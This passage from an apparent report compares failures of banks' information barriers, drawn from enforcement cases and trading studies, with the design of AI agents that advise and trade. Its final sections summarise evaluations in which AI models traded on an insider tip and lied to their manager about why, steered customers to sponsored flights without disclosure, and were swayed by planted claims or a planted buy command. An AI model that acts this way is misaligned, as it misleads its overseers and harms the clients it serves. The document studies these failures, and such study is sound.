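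The monitoring was also badly matched to the risk. Compliance staff missed hundreds of huddles, and reviewers of suspicious trades did not know which stocks analysts had discussed. The software raised an alert only when one of Goldman's own accounts had made at least $650,000 or an active institutional client had made at least $3 million. It still produced 740 alerts over two and a half years, and reviewers closed all but one after a limited review. In 2007 a junior analyst wrote in a colleague's evaluation that some clients knew of upgrades and downgrades in advance. The SEC found no record that anyone followed this up.

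Analysts had a personal reason to say as much as they could. Traders, salespeople and clients all contributed to their evaluations, and the votes of high-priority clients counted for more. So the firm was relying on a vague rule to restrain analysts while rewarding them for testing its limits. Goldman ended the programme in 2011 and settled in 2012 for $22 million, split between the SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. It admitted only the facts it had already accepted in a settlement with Massachusetts.

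### A warning that gives the secret away

The Australian case is better described as a near miss, and it concerns a problem that a bank can face even when its wall works. A trader who is kept unaware of a deal can buy shares for the bank in its own client's target. The Federal Court of Australia set out the facts in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Citigroup Global Markets Australia Pty Limited* (2007). On Friday 19 August 2005, Citigroup was advising the transport company Toll on a takeover bid for its rival Patrick, which Toll would announce on the Monday. The market was full of rumours. That day Andrew Manchee, a proprietary trader whom the wall had kept unaware of Citigroup's role, bought more than a million Patrick shares for the bank. Citigroup kept companies involved in secret deals on a watch list and moved them to its restricted list only when a deal was public,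 because restricting them earlier could have revealed the deal.

A colleague on the private side noticed and alerted the head of equities, Malcolm Sinclair, who knew about the bid. Someone had to stop Manchee without telling him why. Sinclair told Manchee's manager, Paul Darwell, who was also on the public side, that "we may have a problem". Darwell suspected the rumours were true and deliberately did not ask. He invited Manchee outside for a cigarette, asked why he was buying so aggressively, and told him not to buy any more. Manchee went back to his desk and sold nearly 200,000 of the shares.

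An unexplained order to stop buying a stock is a strong hint when takeover rumours about that stock are circulating the same day. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) argued that Manchee had inferred from the order that Citigroup was advising Toll, which made his sales insider trading. Justice Jacobson agreed that an inference drawn from a hint can count as inside information. But Australian law attributed to the bank only what its officers knew, and Manchee was too junior to be an officer. ASIC also had not proved that he drew the inference, since its lawyers never asked him about it in those terms. His selling was also evidence against it, because someone who expected a bid would have kept the shares, which opened 10.9 per cent higher on the Monday.

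ASIC's other insider-trading claim was that the bank itself had traded with inside information all day, because senior executives knew of the bid. Citigroup's wall was a defence to this claim. Australian law excuses a firm whose arrangements "could reasonably be expected to ensure" that the secret did not reach the person who traded, and the judge held that the arrangements need not be perfect. ASIC had made his decision easier by not cross-examining Citigroup's compliance chief on whether they were adequate. ASIC's claim that Citigroup had mismanaged a conflict of interest failed because Toll had signed an engagement letter saying that the bank was not its fiduciary, which meant that the bank owed Toll no special duty of loyalty.

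None of these grounds implies that the warning was safe. The judge attributed the outcome to Darwell's discretion and added that such a result "may not always prevail in the pressured environment of investment banking". Although the written procedures required clearance from compliance staff for inside information, Sinclair approached Darwell without it. The judge did not criticise him and thought written rules could not, in practice, cover every risk.

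Silence can also be a hint. One of ASIC's own witnesses thought the clue behind that day's jump in Patrick's share price was that Citigroup's transport analyst had published nothing after Patrick's profit warning the day before. The judge thought this clue was visible only in hindsight, but restricted lists create the same problem.

### Pay that makes a leak unnecessary

In the late 1990s, banks published research on companies they also hoped to win as investment-banking clients. Uyeda (2025), in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, recalls the allegation that investment bankers influenced the analysts and biased their work. Regulators were concerned that the bankers had a say in analysts' ratings and pay. Twelve banks settled in 2003 and 2004, most in a joint deal worth about $1.4 billion.

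An analyst in this position can be corrupted without seeing any confidential information. She can read in the newspaper which companies are about to sell shares, and she knows who influences her bonus. Even a perfect barrier around confidential files would not keep either fact from her. The broker's assistant has the same built-in favouritism, except that it comes from a training reward instead of a bonus.

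The settlement therefore did more than restrict information. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) lists strict barriers, separate funding for research and standard disclosures among the settlement's requirements. Compliance or legal staff also often had to sit in on conversations between analysts and bankers, a practice known as chaperoning.

These undertakings are no longer in force. The SEC consented on 5 December 2025 to end those that remained (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and Cook, who runs FINRA, confirms in *Time to Move On* that the court approved. FINRA's Rule 2241 now governs the same conflicts at the surviving banks and at more than 250 other firms. The rule bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and an analyst's pay may not depend on contributions to investment-banking business.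 Firms must still have information barriers, but they can decide when to use a chaperone.

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that dropping the chaperones could make analysts corrupt again. Cook replies that when banks competed in 2014 to handle a company's share sale, analysts at firms bound by the settlement broke the rules against soliciting business, as did analysts at a firm that was not bound by it. Cook has an interest in defending FINRA's rules, and the episode can't show how much misconduct chaperones prevented. Still, a chaperone can only listen for the effects of bias, and the restrictions on pay, which act on its cause, remain in place.

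### The equivalent faults in an AI agent

Each of these failures has a close counterpart in a system like the broker's assistant.

| How the wall failed | Case | Equivalent fault in an AI agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Virtu | Both roles use the same login to one store of client data, so the executing role can look up any client's plan |
| An authorised person passed the secret out | Morgan Stanley (hedge funds) | The advising role, which needs the plan, includes it in a message to an outside agent or service |
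| Consultation without a wall-crossing | Morgan Stanley (public-side traders) | The advising role asks the executing role to price a client's sale, and the question stays in its context while it trades for the broker |
| An undefined exception | Goldman Sachs | A rule blocks "client plans" but allows "market commentary", and the model decides which is which |
| Reviewers lacked the facts they needed | Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | A monitor sees each order but not what the executing role had read, or when |
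| A warning that informs | Citigroup | The coordinator blocks trades in a stock only when a client has plans for it, so the refusal reveals the plan |
| Pay that rewards bias | 2003 research settlement | Training rewards the model for the broker's revenue, and it favours the broker without any client's secret |

The match is imperfect, and open access is probably worse for a model than for a person. Virtu's traders could have gone fifteen months without opening the database. If software automatically copies the contents of a shared store into a model's context, the model receives the secret even if it never searched for it. In the banks' case, Darwell sensed what he shouldn't ask and chose his words accordingly. A coordinator that returns a fixed refusal will not adjust its wording like this unless an engineer anticipated the problem.

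Some parts of enforcing a barrier should be easier in software. A deployer can route all of an agent's messages through recorded channels, which would have exposed Passi's telephone calls. Engineers can also inspect or change a training reward more directly than a bank can change what its staff want. These measures help only if the deployer is willing to use them.

### Leaks and successes that never reach a regulator

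Like Poser's examples, enforcement cases are a poor guide to how often barriers fail, because they include only the leaks that someone detected and a regulator chose to pursue. Morgan Stanley's leaks went on for three years until the government uncovered them. An employee who leaked once, by telephone, for a modest profit would probably never appear in the record. Goldman's alert thresholds would not have flagged even a series of such trades.

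The enforcement record also omits barriers that held, because regulators don't issue orders when a barrier works. A lack of enforcement could mean that barriers worked or that leaks went undetected. The penalties don't measure harm either. Virtu paid $2.5 million over a risk that may never have hurt a customer, in a case that the SEC brought under one chairman and settled under another. Estimating how often barriers fail requires evidence from ordinary trading, including at firms that no regulator has accused.

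## Whether bank barriers hold: what trading data show

Two teams of economists looked for leaks in the records of ordinary trades and reached different results. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023; last revised July 2026) found that German banks traded as though secrets from their lending staff had reached their traders. Lee and colleagues found no sign that currency dealers shared information with investment funds in the same banking groups.

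Neither team could watch information move inside a bank, so both looked for signs of it in trades, assuming that learning a secret changes how someone trades. Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, had argued that trading statistics of this kind could rule out skill and coincidence, the two innocent explanations for a bank's unusual trading returns.

Several earlier studies pointed to leaks. As Haselmann and colleagues recount, Massa and Rehman reported in 2008 that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from a bank in the same group. Ivashina and Sun found in 2011 that institutional investors who took part in a company's loan earned unusually good returns around major changes to the loan's terms. Martin's *Does Information Flow Over the Walls within Large Banking Conglomerates?* summarises a 2011 paper by Martin and Ting Chen, which found that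 bank analysts benefit from their employers' lending relationships. Borrowers often tell lenders about new revenue projections or planned acquisitions well before the public hears of them.

Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu disagreed in 2012, finding little sign of leaks from investment banks' takeover advisers in the trades the banks handled for clients or made as market makers (dealers who stand ready to buy and sell). They argued that their findings, which came from records of individual trades, cast doubt on results based on less detailed data, typically investors' quarterly reports of their holdings. According to Lee and colleagues, none of these studies uses data from after 2013, so they provide little evidence about walls under the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

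### German banks and their borrowers' shares

German law requires a bank to obtain financial information about a company before lending to it, and loan contracts commonly require the company to report material changes in its business. The same bank may trade the company's shares for its own profit. The United States bans most proprietary trading by banks with insured deposits, but Germany allows it and relies largely on information barriers to keep confidential information held by a bank's lending staff from its traders.

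Haselmann and colleagues linked the central bank's register of loans to the market regulator's record of every securities trade by every bank with a German licence. Both datasets were confidential, and supervisors had never linked them. Between 2012 and 2017, the 47 banks in the sample made about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, in the shares of 618 listed companies. The researchers matched these with 39,994 corporate events, such as earnings reports, profit forecasts and takeovers. They called a bank a company's relationship bank if it was the company's largest lender or provided at least a quarter of its loans.

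For each bank and event, they took the shares the bank bought in the two weeks before the news, subtracted the shares it sold, and divided by the number of shares in existence. They then estimated this equation:

Net purchases = β₁ × relationship + β₂ × (relationship × good news) + event effect + bank-and-industry effect + error

"Relationship" equals 1 for a relationship bank and 0 for any other. "Good news" equals 1 if the share price beat the market around the event. So β₁ measures how relationship banks' trading differed from other banks' before bad news, and β₁ + β₂ measures the same difference before good news. The event effect makes the equation compare banks trading the same shares before the same announcement. The bank-and-industry effect controls for any lasting habit or talent a bank has in a particular industry.

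Analysts can prepare for a scheduled earnings report, so the most informative events are unscheduled ones: early announcements of results, stand-alone forecasts and unexpected dividend changes. The researchers concentrated on those that moved the share price by more than 2 per cent relative to the market. Before bad news, relationship banks sold 0.10 basis points more of the company's shares than other banks did (a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent). Before good news, they bought 0.21 basis points more and sold nearly all of this extra holding within a month. These figures are averages over all banks and events, including the large majority of cases in which a bank did not trade. For a company worth €2.2 billion, the sample average, 0.21 basis points is only about €46,000 of shares.

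The direction of the trades is easier to interpret. Among banks that traded before such news, those with no relationship chose the right direction 49.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A relationship added 9.2 percentage points. Haselmann and colleagues also counted what they call suspicious trades, where a bank traded in the right direction before the news and in the opposite direction afterwards. Guessing would produce these 25 per cent of the time. Banks with no relationship made them 25.8 per cent of the time, and a relationship added 6.2 percentage points.

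Suppose, as a simplification, that every trade is either a guess, which is right half the time, or fully informed and always right. A 9.2-point rise then implies that about 18 per cent of the relationship banks' trades before these events were informed. The other 82 per cent can't all be counted as cases where the barrier worked, because in many of them the lending staff may have had no secret to pass on.

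The researchers also calculated trading profits for 33 of the banks from 2014 to 2017 by revaluing every position daily, as trading desks do. Each lending relationship brought about €400,000 of extra trading profit a quarter. Banks with lending relationships had 11 borrowers on average, so the extra profit came to roughly €4.4 million a quarter per bank. When the researchers compared each bank's profits on the same company with and without a relationship, the estimate doubled to about €800,000 but narrowly missed statistical significance. The banks lost a little money on average when trading shares of companies with which they had no relationship.

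### Ruling out skill

A bank's knowledge of the chemical industry may lead it to lend to chemical companies and also help it trade their shares well. Much of the German study is an attempt to distinguish the effects of such expertise from those of leaked secrets.

Haselmann and colleagues found that banks had an advantage in trading a company's shares only while they were its main lender. Comparing the same bank and company over time, they estimated an effect on purchases before good news of 0.27 basis points during the relationship and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, after it ended. If expertise explained the results, banks should also have had an advantage before the relationship began and for some time after it ended, because expertise takes time to build and doesn't vanish when a loan is repaid.

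The advantage was also larger when borrowers were likely to be disclosing more. In the quarter after a bank made a large new loan, it was more than three times as large as in other quarters. It was also larger for banks that supplied at least half of a company's loans, and much smaller when the researchers included even minor lenders.

The cleverest test uses events that involve two companies, such as a merger or a lawsuit. For example, a bank's borrower may be about to take over a company that has never borrowed much from the bank, so the bank's only special source of information about the target is its own client. Before joint events like this, relationship banks were 20 percentage points more likely to make a suspicious trade in the other company's shares. Before other news from the same companies, they had no advantage. The test has only 742 observations, so the true figure could plausibly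 be anywhere from about 5 to 35 points. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by expertise, which would have to help banks before joint events but not before other news.

Together, these tests make skill an unlikely explanation. But they rely on averages, so they can't identify which trades were informed and aren't enough to convict a trader.

### Signs of concealment

When German banks built suspicious positions in borrowers' shares, they were 10 to 13 percentage points more likely to use an unusually large number of trades, even after Haselmann and colleagues allowed for the size of the position. The same bank also changed how it traded the same company's shares when a lending relationship began or ended. A bank that is trading innocently has no obvious reason to trade a borrower's shares differently from those of other companies.

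The advantage also disappeared before news that moved the price by more than 10 per cent. Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions described in the German regulator's annual reports for those years involved price moves of that size, so a careful insider would have avoided trading before such news.

Both patterns have more ordinary explanations. The researchers acknowledge that splitting an order into small pieces also stops the price from moving against the buyer. News big enough to move a share by more than 10 per cent may have surprised the lenders too.

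The prices that other traders gave relationship banks are harder to explain away. In over-the-counter trades, where each side knows who the other is, the banks paid about one cent a share more for their borrowers' shares than on an exchange, and received about one cent less when they sold. This difference is more than a fifth of the normal gap between buying and selling prices. The banks did not get worse prices for other companies' shares, so their counterparties apparently suspected that they knew something about the borrowers, and charged for the risk. Before good news, the banks tended to build their positions on exchanges, where trading is anonymous.

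### How a trading limit can give a secret away

A loan officer could tell a trader what a borrower has said. Haselmann and colleagues suggest that information could also reach traders through a bank's central risk management unit, without any conversation between the two. Germany requires banks to manage risk across the whole institution, so this unit sits above the wall, where it sees both the loans and the trading positions and sets the limits within which traders work.

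Suppose a company that owes a bank €50 million tells the bank's loan officer that it will issue a profit warning in two weeks. The loan officer raises the bank's estimate of the company's chance of default. The estimate goes to the risk managers, who notice that the trading desk also owns €5 million of the company's shares. The bank could now lose on both the loan and the shares, so they cut the desk's limit for these shares to €2 million without giving a reason. The desk sells €3 million of the shares, and the bank avoids a loss on them when the warning comes out.

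The secret has already changed the bank's trading, even if the trader suspects nothing. A trader who suspects something can also sell the rest or bet that the price will fall.

A cut reveals less when limits often change for other reasons. Suppose 2 per cent of borrowers are about to publish bad news, and risk managers cut the limits for half of them. For unrelated reasons, they also cut the limits for 2 per cent of the remaining borrowers. Out of 1,000 borrowers, they cut about 30 limits, and 10 of these cuts precede bad news. A trader who sees a cut can therefore put the chance of bad news at one in three, up from one in 50. Citigroup faced the same difficulty when it had to stop a trader from buying, but a bank's risk managers face it every week.

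To look for this channel, the researchers worked out each bank's position 15 days before the news, because risk managers have most reason to intervene when that position would lose money. Before good news, relationship banks that had bet on a fall bought 0.81 basis points of the company's shares, compared with 0.16 for those that already owned shares and 0.04 for those with no position. Before bad news, relationship banks that owned shares sold 0.25 basis points, and the researchers detected no trading by the others.

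We would expect these trades if secrets were leaking through limits, but the evidence is indirect. Haselmann and colleagues had no data on limits, and they accept that a private tip could produce the same pattern. A tip also seems to better explain why banks that already owned shares bought more before good news, since a lowered limit can't cause that, although a raised one might.

The channel would be hard to close even if everyone behaved well. Regulators want banks to be safe, and a bank would be less safe if its risk managers ignored what its lenders knew. Yet the EU's Market Abuse Regulation protects a bank only if nobody who influenced a trade had the inside information, and a risk manager who sets a limit arguably influences every trade made under it. The coordinator of an AI system can be in the same position if it reads one role's work before instructing the other.

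### Dealers and funds in the shekel market

Lee and colleagues studied a different barrier, the one between a banking group's currency dealer and its investment funds. The dealer sees its clients' orders, which can indicate where a price is heading, and the funds could profit from knowing. Walls separate the dealer from the funds but not the funds from each other, so the researchers could compare related firms with and without a wall between them.

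The data cover nearly every trade in the Israeli shekel from January 2019 to March 2024, about 20.8 million trades by 46 dealers, 7,775 funds and others. On an average day, the dealers traded $2.8 billion with funds outside their own groups. Over the whole period, they traded a total of $5.51 with funds inside their groups. The banks had no obvious reason to hide leaks in these records, because Israeli regulators collect them but do not enforce the information barriers. Foreign regulators, chiefly the SEC, enforce them.

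The researchers looked for days on which a firm made a trade among the largest 0.1 per cent of its own trades. Firms tend to trade most heavily when they have learned something valuable. If a dealer shares what it has learned, the group's funds should trade more than usual at about the same time. Public news could also increase trading across the market, so the researchers subtracted the change in volume at funds unconnected with the dealer. They also checked the five trading days before each large trade, because a source of information common to both firms would probably have led some of the funds to trade early. They found no such early rise.

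A method that could not detect leaks would also produce results suggesting that walls hold, so the researchers tested theirs on outside funds that regularly trade with a dealer. Earlier work had shown that dealers share information with such clients. The researchers left out any fund that traded with the dealer on the day of the large trade or in the five trading days after it. The table gives the December 2024 draft's figures for the change in volume on the day of the large trade, in standard deviations, a measure of how much a firm's volume normally varies from day to day.

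| Firm that made the large trade | Firm whose volume might respond | Wall between them? | Extra volume that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Fund in the same group | Yes | None detected; increases above 0.53 ruled out |
| Dealer | Outside fund that is a regular client | No | 0.76 |
| Fund | Dealer in the same group | Yes | None detected; increases above 0.08 ruled out |
| Fund | Outside dealer it regularly uses | No | 0.18 |
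| Fund | Fund in the same group, with no dealer in common | No | 1.80 |
| Fund | Fund in the same group, with a dealer in common | No | 3.15 |

Small and medium-sized trades produced no response in any of these pairs, which supports the idea that the largest trades are a sign that information has arrived.

Lee and colleagues describe the result for walled-off firms as precisely zero. That is fair for information passing from funds to dealers, where their data rule out a response even half as big as that of outside dealers. But it is too strong for information passing from dealers to funds, where their data are consistent with a response of 0.5 standard deviations, about two-thirds as big as that of outside clients. This second direction is more worrying for a client who has just given a dealer a large order.

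The averages over the day of the large trade and the next five trading days are less conclusive. The estimate for funds in the dealer's own group is 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.38 to 0.41. That interval includes both the average for outside clients, 0.15, and the average for funds in the same group with no wall between them, 0.24. The evidence is even less precise for crises, such as the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, when leaks might be most tempting. The study estimates the additional response of walled-off funds in those periods at 0.23, with a standard error of 0.69, which would be compatible with no leak or a very big one.

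The December 2024 draft also contained an exception among firms that specialised in currency swaps, where funds responded by 1.95 standard deviations to large trades by their own group's dealers. With so many subgroups, one or two such results can arise by chance, so this is only weak evidence of a leak.

The comparison with funds that have no wall may also exaggerate the walls' effect. One manager could place the same trade for several funds on the same day, and in the data that single decision would look like information sharing. The researchers recognise that a dealer and a fund usually differ more in size and strategy than two funds do, and they found that the result held across many types of fund. Even so, two similar funds may have more use for each other's information than a dealer and a fund would.

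### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each method can detect. The shekel study would probably have missed the German leak, because a loan officer who hears of a coming profit warning makes no large trade to mark the date, and the German banks built their positions from many small trades over two weeks. The study would also have missed a fund that used a secret to cancel a trade or to trade some other currency. The German method needs a company announcement to show who traded in the right direction, so it cannot detect leaks of clients' currency orders.

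The types of trade studied also help reconcile Griffin and colleagues' result with the German one. Griffin and colleagues looked at trades for clients and at market making. Haselmann and colleagues found no significant effect in either when they examined the two separately. The advantage they found came from trades that the banks had labelled as proprietary, which Griffin and colleagues did not study.

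Walls may have improved between the two periods. Lee and colleagues point out that the German data end in 2017, while the United States was still phasing in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after the 2008 crisis. But Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after a 2013 German law that gave banks until July 2016 to move very large proprietary trading operations into separate subsidiaries. This is a weak test, because the law had broad exemptions and left risk management centralized. Nobody has published a comparable study of German banks' trading after 2017, so any improvement over time remains a guess.

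Enforcement also differed. Every banking group in the shekel data does business in the United States, where the SEC can penalise a firm for a weak information barrier without proving that anyone misused confidential information, as it did with Virtu. In Germany, separate agencies held the loan records and the trading records. A German bank that split its trades and avoided trading on the biggest news had little reason to expect that anyone would compare the two sets of records.

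The banks' nationality is a less convincing explanation, because the samples probably overlap. The German study includes all the country's large universal banks, and Lee and colleagues mention a Deutsche Bank subsidiary when they explain how they identified the groups in their data. If one group's barrier worked in the currency market but let information pass between its lenders and share traders, the type of business or its supervision is a more likely cause than the group's general culture.

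The two studies also involved different kinds of secrets. Exchange rates adjust to news so quickly that a dealer's private information rarely gives an advantage for more than a few trading days. The fund can use it only if it arrives almost at once, probably by a call or message that the bank records. News of a profit warning can stay valuable for weeks, which leaves time for it to leak through a remark over lunch or a change in a trading limit. Walls should therefore contain short-lived secrets more easily, though neither study compared the two kinds within one bank.

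The remaining difference is whether anyone had to combine the facts. In Germany, the bank owned both the loan and the shares, so a central unit had to consider them together. A fund mostly invests other people's money, and a bank's risk managers have much less reason to limit its currency positions because of something a dealer knows. This explanation fits both results and would explain why a wall could fail even where staff obeyed every rule about whom they could talk to, but it is still a conjecture. Testing it would require the banks' own records of when limits changed and who saw the changes.

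### What survives both studies

In the shekel study, funds with no wall between them responded strongly to each other's large trades. Walled-off pairs showed no comparable same-day response, even though banking groups have strong financial reasons to share information. Managers who run several funds may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. These results make it hard to argue that walls are only a legal fiction, as Poser suspected some were.

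The existence of a wall is also weak evidence that it works. The law made walls the main safeguard against German banks misusing borrowers' secrets, yet the banks' traders still did better when their lending colleagues had useful information to pass on. Tuch noted in 2014 that walls kept their legal effect even though studies had shown them failing in important settings. The German evidence makes the gap between their legal effect and their actual performance look wider.

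An information barrier also protects confidential information only from the people on the other side of it. In the shekel market, a dealer's outside clients responded to its large trades on days when its sister funds showed no detectable response. Some of what those clients learned may have been the dealer's own analysis, which it was free to share. But where the information came from another client's order, the barrier had not stopped it from reaching outside clients, even though it had kept it from the sister funds.

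## Conflicted behaviour in AI agents: how much of it depends on what they know

Economists have to infer from a bank's trades what its traders knew. Researchers who test AI agents write the agent's context, so they know which facts it had, and they can repeat the same decision hundreds of times. That makes it easier to judge whether withholding a fact would have prevented misconduct.

The case for an information barrier is clear only when an agent's misconduct depends on a fact it doesn't need for its job. Some misconduct results instead from an instruction or a training reward, and would continue even if the agent knew much less. Some results from facts the agent must read to do its job.

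### A tip the trader had no use for

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a simulation in which GPT-4 managed a struggling firm's share portfolio. Market analysis recommended holding the shares of a company called Linear Group. A colleague then wrote that a surprise merger would soon sharply raise the share price, and that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered them acting on inside information. GPT-4 traded on the tip. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI insider risk, recounts that the model consistently hid its real reason when it reported to its manager.

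*I'm Sorry Dave* also cautions that this need not involve an intention to deceive in the human sense. The model had a goal of making money and may not have inferred, as most people would, that it should do what management wants. An information barrier would work whatever the trader's motives.

Later results vary a great deal between models. *Chat Bankman-Fried* mentions failed attempts to reproduce the first part of the experiment. For *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) of the Aithos Foundation ran the experiment on seven newer models, with 36 wordings of the same dilemma and 300 runs of each. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip. Models from the DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families often did trade, and how often they did so depended heavily on trivial changes of wording. Llama 3.3 70B traded in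 88 per cent of runs when its employer was called Phoenix Asset Management, but in 43 per cent when it was called Meridian Partners. Three models went from never trading on the tip to doing so in at least 70 per cent of runs, depending only on such details. A deployer who tested one wording and saw no misconduct would therefore have little evidence of how the model would behave under another.

Results from the published scenario may also overstate the problem. *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* reports that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 broke the rules more often when they received the scenario's exact text. It suggests that models can develop such blind spots when a well-known test enters their training data.

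*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant follow-up study for an agent that both advises and acts. It compared a single trading agent with a team of three. One agent gathered information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and reported to the manager. The second and third agents had roles close to advising and executing. The researchers used seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They varied the instructions and the pressure on the firm, and ran each arrangement 14,000 times.

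Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4 per cent of runs, and teams did so in 68.2 per cent. After trading, both hid the reason in about nine cases out of ten and almost always kept up the lie when the manager asked directly. Instructions to behave ethically helped, but much less in teams, which still traded, lied and persisted in the lie in 37 per cent of runs, compared with 7 per cent for single agents.

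Dividing the work between an adviser and a trader made the misconduct more common. Each agent received everything that earlier agents had written, including the tip, so the division was not an information barrier. The first agent's job description also told it to communicate relevant private signals, which may have made the tip look like legitimate input by the time it reached the trader. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the increase came from this and how much from having several agents, but it is a good reason not to assume that agents with separate roles have separate information.

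Training reduced the misconduct without withholding any information from the models. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, and then trained each model further to match the word choices of a small honesty-trained model. Persistent lying fell from 62 per cent of team runs to 15 per cent. That is a large improvement, but 15 per cent would still be an alarming rate for a broker.

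Withholding the tip would have prevented all of these trades, since an agent can't trade on a merger it has never heard of. It might still buy the shares on a hunch, but that is legal. The trader had no proper use for the tip, so withholding it would not have hindered its legitimate work. Likewise, an agent that trades for the broker's own profit has no proper use for a client's plan to sell 200,000 shares, and withholding the plan would prevent the agent from trading on it. But the tip arrived unasked in a message from a colleague, so a barrier that only kept the trader out of the deal files would not have stopped it.

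All the models in these reruns date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not apply to the agents now on sale. The results do suggest that refusal depends on the model, and that a broker who builds an assistant on a cheaper model can't assume it will refuse.

### An instruction to favour a seller

Biased advice is harder to trace to a particular fact the agent knows. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. They told each model which airlines paid the booking company extra commission, and encouraged but did not strictly require it to put those airlines' flights first. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

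Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. When a customer had already chosen another airline, GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight 88 per cent of the time. Across all models, about two-thirds of the replies that brought up a sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship.

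Models that comply are arguably doing what their makers intended. Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI's published specification of February 2025 ranks the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. A human agent who secretly took such instructions from someone other than the client would breach the duty of loyalty.

The context in this experiment contained both a fact (which airlines pay commission) and an instruction (favour them). Removing the airlines' names would make the instruction impossible to follow, but the company included them so that the agent could follow it. The size of the commission is a better test of whether knowledge matters, because researchers can vary it without changing the instruction. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. They varied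 the commission for one of the older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 runs for each combination of commission and customer's wealth. The table gives the share of runs in which the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

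Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by five points at most, and sometimes lowered it. Hiding the commission from this model would have achieved almost nothing, because the instruction alone was enough to produce the conflicted behaviour. GPT-3.5 Turbo is very old, but Wu and colleagues also found no consistent response to the commission among much newer models. Some of those recommended sponsored flights so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate.

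The customer's wealth mattered far more. Some of this is sensible, since a person with $500 can't buy a $1,200 ticket. But even when the request only hinted at a customer's circumstances, Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the sponsored flight to privileged customers 64 per cent of the time and to disadvantaged ones 49 per cent. A booking agent needs to know what a customer is willing to spend, but rarely their occupation or savings. Withholding those facts would stop it from singling out richer customers for the worse deal, but it would still favour sponsors and might do so equally across customers.

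Company instructions to act only in the customer's interest had uneven effects. In tests by Wu and colleagues, many models recommended fewer sponsored flights when given such instructions, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended them at rates above 90 per cent. In the test by Maier and colleagues, the same kind of instruction reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45 to 26 per cent.

Customers did better by adding a sentence of their own. Maier and colleagues tested four such sentences on all 12 models. The most effective asked for a neutral comparison table of every flight, followed by the cheapest acceptable choice. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent on the open-weight models, and from 53 per cent to zero on the two OpenAI models.

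The paper's title attributes most of the improvement to the table, which seems too generous because the sentence also told the model how to choose. Another sentence, which asked only for the cheapest acceptable flight and did not mention a table, brought the open-weight models down to 2.4 per cent. Telling the model to ignore any request to favour sponsors brought them down to 3.7 per cent, while asking it to act as an independent adviser brought them down only to 20.1 per cent. A definite rule that left no room for the company's preference worked best. The sponsors' names stayed in the context throughout, so none of this improvement came from hiding them from the models.

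A rule like that is easy to state for flights, where the cheaper of two similar tickets is better, but the broker's client deciding whether to sell this week or next has no equally simple rule to give. Not every customer will think to ask, either. In another test, a person in financial distress asked for advice from a model that had been told to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 runs, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did so in the original study, which shows that a model can decline a harmful promotion even when it knows who the sponsor is.

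All of this steering came from written instructions. Wu and colleagues note that a company could also train a model by rewarding it for recommending sponsors. Such a model would resemble the research analysts whose bonuses depended on bankers, and it might favour sponsors without being instructed to.

### Facts the agent has to read

An agent can also choose badly when nobody has told it a secret or asked it to favour anyone. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, had models pick the best of a few options in shopping, hiring and academic paper review. In the shopping test, the best product met all the customer's requirements and each rival missed exactly one. The researchers then added a persuasive detail to one of the rivals, without changing its quality.

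In the shopping test, a claim of more than 10,000 sales in the past month reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 84.0 to 55.5 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 86.0 to 66.5. In the paper-review test, adding a famous affiliation to a weaker paper reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 95.0 to 57.0 per cent. Cruder tricks had less predictable effects. A planted command to buy one product more than halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy but did not reduce Gemini 3 Pro's.

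These details mattered when the options were close. In the hiring test, a false endorsement lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.5 points when the best candidate was ahead on one of three criteria, but had no effect on accuracy when the candidate was ahead on two. The broker's choice between two comparable funds is similarly close.

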